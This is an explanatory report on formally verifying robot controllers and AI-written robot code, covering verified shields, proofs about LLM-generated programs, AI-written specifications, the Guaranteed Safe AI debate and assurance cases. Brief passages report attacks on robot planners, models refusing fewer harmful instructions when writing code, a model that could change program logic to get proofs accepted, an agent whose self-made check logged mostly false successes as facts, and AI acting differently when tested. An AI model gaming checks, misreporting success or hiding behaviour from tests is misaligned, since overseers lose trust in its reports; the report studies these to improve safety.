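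In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that had already learned a task. One task was a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in test games. But when the team tried to prove that the tree never loses, a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer.

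They proved less about their other tasks. For a cart that balances a pole, the safety proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the Atari version of Pong, they had no equations describing the game, so they calculated only how far its state can change before the tree picks a different action. Like the robustness proofs for images, this calculation doesn't show that the action is a good one.

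*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses an arrangement like Simplex, with a neural network as the main controller and a verified program, called a *shield*, as its backup. In one task, a pendulum had to stay within 23° of upright. The network alone broke this limit in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the shield it never did, and the shield intervened only 65 times in five million steps.

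The team also made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, and their tool built a new shield in about ten minutes, but it needed the equations for the heavier pendulum. A robot that picks up an unexpected load has no such equations, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that existing algorithms could infer them from experiments.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents Revel, a system that improves the shield as the network learns and proves each new version safe. Two other learning algorithms, one of them designed for safe exploration, each broke the safety rules during training in eight of the paper's ten tasks. Anderson and colleagues warn that a poor description of the environment or the safety property may give users a false sense of security.

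| Work | Task | Property proved | Equations of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Simplified Pong | Never loses | Given |
| Bastani and colleagues | Pole on a cart | Pole stays up for ten steps | Given, then approximated |
| Bastani and colleagues | Atari Pong | Small changes don't alter the action, at five states | Unavailable |
| Zhu and colleagues | 15 control tasks | Never reaches an unsafe state | Given |
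| Anderson and colleagues | 10 control tasks | Avoids unsafe states for a limited time | Worst-case bounds built by hand |

None of these results comes from a physical robot, and none of the teams learned the equations from data. The programs are also not always readable. The tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through trees that deep themselves.

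### A proof about five lines of code

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few examples of instructions with matching Python code, and it then wrote code for new instructions such as "move the red block a bit to the right". The programs are short because they call existing functions to find objects and move the robot. Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no calls to `exec` or `eval`, and no special variables that start with two underscores. These checks help protect the computer but don't cover where the robot's arm will go.

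Suppose a language model writes this program for a mobile robot:

```
x = detect("cup")
if path_clear(x):
    move_to(x)
else:
    stop()
```

The specification says that the program must never call `move_to` unless `path_clear` has just returned true. The proof is easy, since the program has only two branches, and it holds whatever answers the functions give. But the person who asked for the cup relies on much more than that:

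| Call | What it has to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| `detect("cup")` | Return the position of a real cup | It finds a cup's reflection in a window |
| `path_clear(x)` | Return true only if nothing is in the way | The laser goes through a glass door |
| `move_to(x)` | Follow the path and stop for obstacles | The floor is wet |
| `stop()` | Bring the robot to rest in time | The brakes engage late |

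The proof assumes that each call does what it is specified to do. The program doesn't include the robot's speed, braking deceleration or control period, which together gave the 0.60 m.

Suppose the cup is 3 m away and the robot drives at up to 1 m/s. The trip takes at least three seconds, but the program checks the path only once, before the robot moves. Somebody walking at 1 m/s can cover 3 m in that time and step in front of the robot. Whether the robot then stops depends on the code inside `move_to`. The proof about the five lines is the same whether or not that code checks for people during the trip.

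*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of proof. The method converts a language model's program into a diagram of states and transitions, and a model checker compares it with rules in *temporal logic*, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". Each perception call becomes a statement that is true or false, and each action call becomes a flag recording that the program made the call. The answers from perception may change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so the proof doesn't assume that any of them are likely. But a rule can only require the program to stop when the perception function *reports* a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee covers all possible scenarios, which is true of sequences of function calls but not of events on the road.

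The paper's abstract also says that verified programs remain safe when a robot runs one after another. The theorem additionally requires that the step from one program to the next doesn't break a rule. Suppose a rule forbids driving immediately after raising the arm. If one program ends by raising the arm and the next starts by driving, running them in that order breaks the rule, even though each program obeys it on its own.

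### Newer checks on AI-written robot code

Many recent systems translate instructions or safety rules into temporal logic and check the model's plan against them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, including RoboGuard, which uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into logic. When attackers tried to trick the robot's planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. It did much worse in a later benchmark with other attacks, where one type of attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

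*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi et al., 2026) describes a system that first rejects commands that look unsafe. It then gives each remaining command a contract stating what must always hold, when an action may start, and when it must be aborted. For carrying a cup, the contract might require that the cup stays upright, that the gripper has closed before the arm moves, and that the arm stops if somebody comes within half a metre. The solver Z3 checks these constraints, but the robot still has to sense whether the cup is upright. In tests on 230 tasks, the system accepted far fewer defective commands than existing methods while still accepting most harmless ones.

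These checks cover little about motion. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) address it in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*. Their system uses recorded data to calculate everywhere the robot could go under the language model's plan. If any of those places overlaps an obstacle, the system adjusts the plan or falls back on a safe one. The team tested this in simulation and on real hardware. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can always stop within a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the data are sufficient to bound how sharply the robot's response can change between recorded situations. Most of these assumptions also apply in the wall example, so replacing the hand-written equations with data removes only some of that example's assumptions.

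The term "formal verification" can also refer to a check that falls short of a proof. In *T3 Planner* (2025), the last check on a generated controller simulates typical cases and evaluates a temporal-logic formula on the runs. The formula makes the pass criterion precise, but the check is still a simulation.

Verifying the library is more promising than verifying each program that calls it. If `move_to` contains a monitor like the one in VeriPhy's sandbox, the monitor can reject a dangerous command whichever program requested it. A developer then has to state the assumptions about brakes and sensors only once. Li and colleagues report a simple version of this for drones. In 110 simulated attempts to make a drone leave its permitted zone, the language model refused 48, and the server that controls the drone blocked the other 62.

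The server's check matters because models refuse harmful instructions less often when they write code. According to Li and colleagues, seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when they answered in text but only 25% when they wrote programs. But a monitor inside `move_to` can enforce only requirements about movement, so it cannot check whether the robot is bringing somebody the right medicine.

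### What is left when proofs are cheap

In autumn 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain equations, along with a version in Lean. Scott Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, reproduces a talk notice that describes the write-up as not especially readable for human mathematicians. With a Lean version, people don't have to follow every step, but they must still read the theorem's statement and check that it is the one they wanted.

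Checking that the formal statement is the right one is fairly easy for a well-known conjecture, because experts agreed on the statement long before anybody proved it. There is no agreed statement for a new robot in a particular hospital. The statement has to describe the robot's brakes, its sensors and the people in the corridor, and a better prover won't show whether that description is correct.

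AI systems are also writing proofs about programs. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify a program. The model produced correct proofs for 86% of a standard benchmark. Their tool also stops the model from changing the program's logic, which would be an easy way to get a proof accepted. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, with high-level guidance from people, proved one stage of a compiler correct. Such proofs could cover some of the unverified compiler code where earlier studies found bugs.

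Even these proofs start from a formal statement. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that proves programs correct in Lean, takes the program and its specification as given and does not address how informal requirements are translated into that specification.

### When the AI also writes the specification

Suppose an engineer asks for a robot that stays at least 1 m away from people, and one AI system writes both the specification and the controller. Both measure the distance from the sensor in the middle of the robot. The proof succeeds, but the body extends 0.4 m beyond the sensor, so the robot can come within 0.6 m of somebody. If someone else had written the specification and measured from the edge of the body, the proof would have failed and revealed the misunderstanding.

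Such mistakes can be common. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% described the right problem. At least 69% were solvable but wrong, so a robot could follow a provably correct plan to the wrong goal. Newer models probably do better, although Li and colleagues also cite a study that did not settle how accurate GPT-5's formal models were.

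A specification can also be correct but too weak. Li and colleagues describe industrial controller programs sabotaged so that they never finish. These programs would have satisfied the most obvious safety rule for a valve. A specification without a liveness property won't detect this fault, just as it won't detect a robot that never moves again.

An AI system that writes its own test for success can also mislead itself. In the SEAR benchmark, an agent practising simulated robot tasks used 16 attempts to calibrate a check for whether it had put an object in the right place. The check then reported 699 successes, 91% of them wrongly, and the agent saved these results in its memory as facts. This check was learned and was not a formal specification, but a wrong specification could spread in the same way if later programs relied on it.

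Errors like these also occur in specifications that an AI didn't write on the spot. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found 22 bugs in seven established simulation benchmarks. One success check counted a bottle as being in the bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. So AI-written specifications need the same scrutiny as any others, ideally from somebody who didn't write the program.

Some developers divide the work between AI systems. In *As You Wish* (2026), which describes a mission planner for farm robots, a separate language-model agent writes the logic used for verification. This should help with careless mistakes, but two agents can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Developers can also test a program after proving it correct, as *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) does with an independent set of test cases. If the proof succeeds but the tests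 fail, the specification is probably wrong.

### When the AI also writes the plant model

Plant models are harder to check, because no program exists to compare them with. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 20 university physics problems about motion, asking them to model each problem in an extension of dL. An automatic checker compared each result with the known answer. OpenAI's o3 did best, succeeding on 14 problems in at least one of five attempts. GPT-4o succeeded on four. Most of o3's failures may have been correct models that were too complex for the checker.

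In their worked example, a point covers half its distance at one speed and the rest at two others, and the model should be true only for the correct average speed. The first version was also vacuous, because it let the point travel for zero seconds. The point then covers no distance, which is consistent with any average speed, so the model accepted every answer. The checker caught the error only because it had the textbook answer.

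There is no textbook answer for a new robot, but the developer can record how the robot moves and check whether the model allows that motion. This test doesn't depend on who wrote the model. Writing the model formally can also expose forgotten assumptions. After Kabra and colleagues fixed the error, the textbook's formula still didn't quite match, because it is correct only if the distance isn't zero and certain speeds are positive.

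### What cheap proofs make affordable

Researchers made many of the simplifications in earlier proofs to save human effort. Even so, the waypoint robot's two proofs needed hundreds of human interventions. If AI systems can do this work, models that describe the robot better become practical.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The researchers connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five difficult problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. GPT-5 proposed a proof, KeYmaera X reported where it failed, and GPT-5 summarised what it had learned and tried again. It proved all five, with a budget of eight runs and $24 in model fees. One had taken a human expert three days. Another modelled a train with air brakes whose effect changes over time and resistance that depends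 non-linearly on speed, which is much closer to a real train than a model with a constant b.

Without the summaries, the system solved only two of the five. In four cases, a second tool also worked out missing starting conditions and a set of safe control decisions. People had still written the equations of motion, and somebody has to check that a real train satisfies the starting conditions the AI chose.

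At $24 per proof, a team could verify its controller every day for less than $9,000 a year. For under $500, it could plant 20 bugs in the controller, one at a time, and check that each proof attempt fails. Developers could also search for less cautious rules, like the one for a robot that drives in small circles.

Measuring the robot doesn't get easier in the same way, and a more detailed model usually needs more measurements. If an update changes only the program, a new proof and the old measurements may be enough, provided the new program stays within the speeds and commands already measured. If an AI finds a faster way to drive, the robot may go outside that range, and then the team has to measure it again.

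## Can the remaining gap be closed, or only stated?

However easy proofs become to produce, somebody still has to show that the model in the proof matches the physical robot. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a proof can ever show this.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the station's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

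Smith's reason is that a computer acts on a model, and every model leaves out most of the world. Logicians have a theory of how a program relates to its model, but according to Smith nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification written in terms of the same model, so the proof can succeed even if that model leaves out the moon. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

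Even within the model, the specification can fail to match what the programmer intended. Smith imagined a program that should split a number into two factors. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14, which satisfy the specification. If the programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, it may return −1 and −14. Smith still thought correctness proofs were very useful, because attempting one forces people to spell out their model and often exposes bugs.

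The dL proofs go further than the ones Smith had in mind because they include a model of the robot's motion and can expose a wrong braking threshold. But that model can leave out a wet floor, just as the radar's model left out the moon. Reachset conformance now provides part of the theory that Smith found missing. It defines exactly when safety properties carry over from a model to a robot, although engineers can check it only on samples.

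### Fetzer's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general argument in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). In outline, it runs:

1. A mathematical proof derives conclusions about abstract objects, such as algorithms, from axioms and definitions.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and its behaviour depends on physical causes in the hardware.
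3. Claims about physical causes are not true by definition. People can support them only by observation, which never excludes an exception.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a computer runs it.

This is hard to dispute if "guarantee" means unconditional certainty. But a proof can also take physical claims as premises. In Jackson's formula, E, S ⊢ R, the requirement R is about the world, and the proof establishes R if E is true. Nobody can prove E, for the reason given in Fetzer's third premise, but the conditional statement is no less true or useful.

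Many computer scientists reacted angrily. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published the article, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a five-line refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the literal claim, but a specification that every program meets is useless for verifying a robot's behavior.

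Paulson (*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, 2025) replies to Fetzer that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem, and has had dramatic effects in the real world. The comparison fits the conditional reading well, because physicists trust the theorem only as far as experiments support the theory behind it. Paulson also says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

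Fetzer's position was milder than his title suggested. He insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. In a newsgroup exchange (Fetzer and Martin 1990), he wrote that proof alone might be enough for a video game but not for radiation therapy, which also needs testing. Martin disagreed with almost nothing in Fetzer's summary of the debate.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

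Suppose the robot from the wall example hits the wall. If the 0.60 m rule was proved correct, investigators don't have to consider that the rule itself was wrong. They can start with the proof's assumptions and check the brakes, the distance readings, the timing and the code. The study by Fonseca and colleagues suggests this is a good way to search, since most of the bugs they found in verified server software were in the connecting code.

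A list of assumptions doesn't make the search easy, though. "The robot moves as the equations describe" is a single assumption, but a ramp, a heavy load or a puddle can each make it false.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives figures that suggest roughly how much proofs about software could achieve. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs had eliminated every software failure and changed nothing else, about 40% of missions would still have failed. Saving one mission in ten would matter a lot to a space agency, but it is far from guaranteeing a safe landing. Perseverance's engineers used a verification tool on the rover's landing software, and Dickson points out that the tool's guarantee didn't cover the physical landing.

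### Guaranteed safe AI

Dickson was responding to researchers who want proofs to protect people from advanced AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing can miss serious failures, especially if an AI system behaves differently when it detects a test. They propose a guarantee with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm. In the wall example, these parts are the equations of motion, the condition *safe* and KeYmaera X.

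Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. They place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because level 4 is for models formally verified against the laws of physics, and the robot's b = 1 m/s² came from a data sheet or a brake test rather than from those laws.

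They expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that every other approach to AI safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

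The formula is correct, but its requirements are hard to meet. A robot that makes twenty decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour. For a 99% chance that the model holds for the whole hour, ε can be at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 21 million steps without a mismatch, or 12 days of driving. That figure assumes every step is an independent sample, which is not true of successive steps on the same floor.

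Dickson argues that adequate models and data won't be available soon for the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, for example, a model would have to simulate a human body with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of that body, and scientists at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain.

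One commenter objected that Dickson attacked a stronger claim than the proposals make. A proof that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain listed pathogens requires no model of the human body. Similarly, a proof that a robot's controller never commands more than 0.3 m/s requires no model of people, but it doesn't show that 0.3 m/s is slow enough to be safe.

Dickson also objects that even a valid proof can't show that it describes a particular physical machine. This applies directly to robots, since the same proof can cover two robots of the same model whose brakes differ. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection.

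### Can a model be cautious enough and still useful?

Nora Ammann, who helped run a British research programme on this approach, answered Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but says the model needs to be *sound*, not exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature stays below 50, whatever its exact value. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. A runtime monitor can switch to a backup controller if observations stop fitting the model. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

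Monitoring is useful even with a proof, because the proof's guarantee is conditional on assumptions that a monitor can check and the proof can't. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was therefore mistaken to say that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The commenter also called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be useful. That objection is more serious, and the robot example suggests that whether a model can be both sound and useful varies from one assumption to the next.

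A sound model of the brakes is practical. Allowing for braking at half strength roughly doubles the distance the robot needs from a fixed wall. A sound limit on how fast people move exists but is impractical, since a robot that allowed for the fastest runner in the IEEE slides would need more than 14 m of clear floor. No reasonable limit on the measurement error is sound for a glass door that the laser doesn't detect. So Ammann is right about some of the assumptions, and Dickson is right about others that matter just as much.

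Part of the disagreement is about wording. Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

### ARIA changes course

Ammann helped run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. One of its original aims was to use AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, so it could have produced evidence on this dispute.

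ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now likely to produce less work on physical systems. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme was dropping its plan to develop specialised AI models, because general models would soon have most of the necessary skills. It moved the £18 million set aside for this to software tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and doesn't say that modelling the physical world had proved too hard.

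Ammann has since taken over as director. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists robots and medical devices as possible later applications, but the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over proof work, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Ammann also treats Dickson's question about which machine a proof describes as an open problem.

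### Assurance cases

Engineers have long had to approve machines based on assumptions they couldn't prove. Their usual method is the *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. When the main claim is about safety, they call it a *safety case*.

A safety argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this robot will not injure anyone in this corridor", which is divided into narrower claims until a proof, a test or a review can support each one. The argument must also include reasons why the narrower claims together establish the broad one. A dL proof supplies one step, that the robot keeps its distance if the brakes, sensors and timing are as assumed. A reviewer then checks whether the remaining evidence supports those assumptions.

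An assurance case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

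### What three standards require

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The Tempe crash is an example, because the perception software worked as its developers had designed it. The standard requires developers to look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual road user, that make a working system behave dangerously. A glass door is a triggering condition for a laser scanner that works as its data sheet describes. Developers must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable, both in scenarios they know to be hazardous and in those they haven't discovered yet. For the undiscovered scenarios, they can offer only statistical evidence and a thorough search.

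UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It requires an independently assessed safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the case must address. Developers must also define measurements that show whether the case's claims remain true once the product is in use. For the robot, one such measurement could be the number of stops per week in which it braked at less than 1 m/s².

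The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, includes rules for people and robot arms working in the same space. One option is to limit the force and pressure of any contact, which the collision proofs don't address. Another is to keep a *protective separation distance*, which is the distance the person and the robot can cover before the robot has stopped, plus allowances for measurement errors. This closely resembles the condition for passive safety. Walking speed is usually assumed to be 1.6 m/s. Using that value instead of 1 m/s raises the wheeled robot's clearance from 1.70 m to 2.36 m. Driverless carts fall under a different standard, but the calculation is the same.

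### An assumption table for the robot

The same approach works on a small scale for this report's example robot. Suppose it drives along a hospital corridor at up to 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s², T = 0.05 s and V = 1.6 m/s. With 0.1 m allowed for position measurement error, it accelerates only if the nearest obstacle is more than 2.46 m away.

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor | Response if false |
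|---|---|---|---|
| It brakes at 1 m/s² or more | Brake tests on wet floors and ramps, with the heaviest load | Brake test every morning; speed check in every cycle | Recalculate: at 0.8 m/s² the distance becomes 3.02 m |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Walking speeds measured in this corridor | Record of everyone who moves faster | Stop at once; later raise V |
| Position errors are at most 0.1 m | Test runs past objects at known positions | Comparison of laser and ultrasonic readings | Use the shorter reading and slow down |
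| Every obstacle appears in the sensor data | Survey of the building for glass and low objects | Ultrasonic sensor; contact bumper | Stop; keep the robot out of that area |
| Each decision takes effect within 0.05 s | Measured delay from sensor to brakes | Separate timer | Timer cuts motor power and applies the brakes |
| The program makes only permitted choices | Proof that covers the machine code | Controller monitor | Brake instead |
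| Keeping this distance while moving prevents the injuries that matter | Review with nurses and patients | Reports of injuries and near misses | Change the specification and prove it again |

Only the row about the program has a proof as evidence. The row about missed obstacles is probably the weakest, because a soft curtain can absorb the ultrasonic signal and the bumper reacts only after the robot touches something. Developers might therefore spend their next month on that row instead of a more detailed proof.

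The responses need evidence too. Most rely on braking, so they fail if the first assumption is badly wrong. A robot that might lose its brakes completely needs a second, independent way to stop, which needs its own row in the table.
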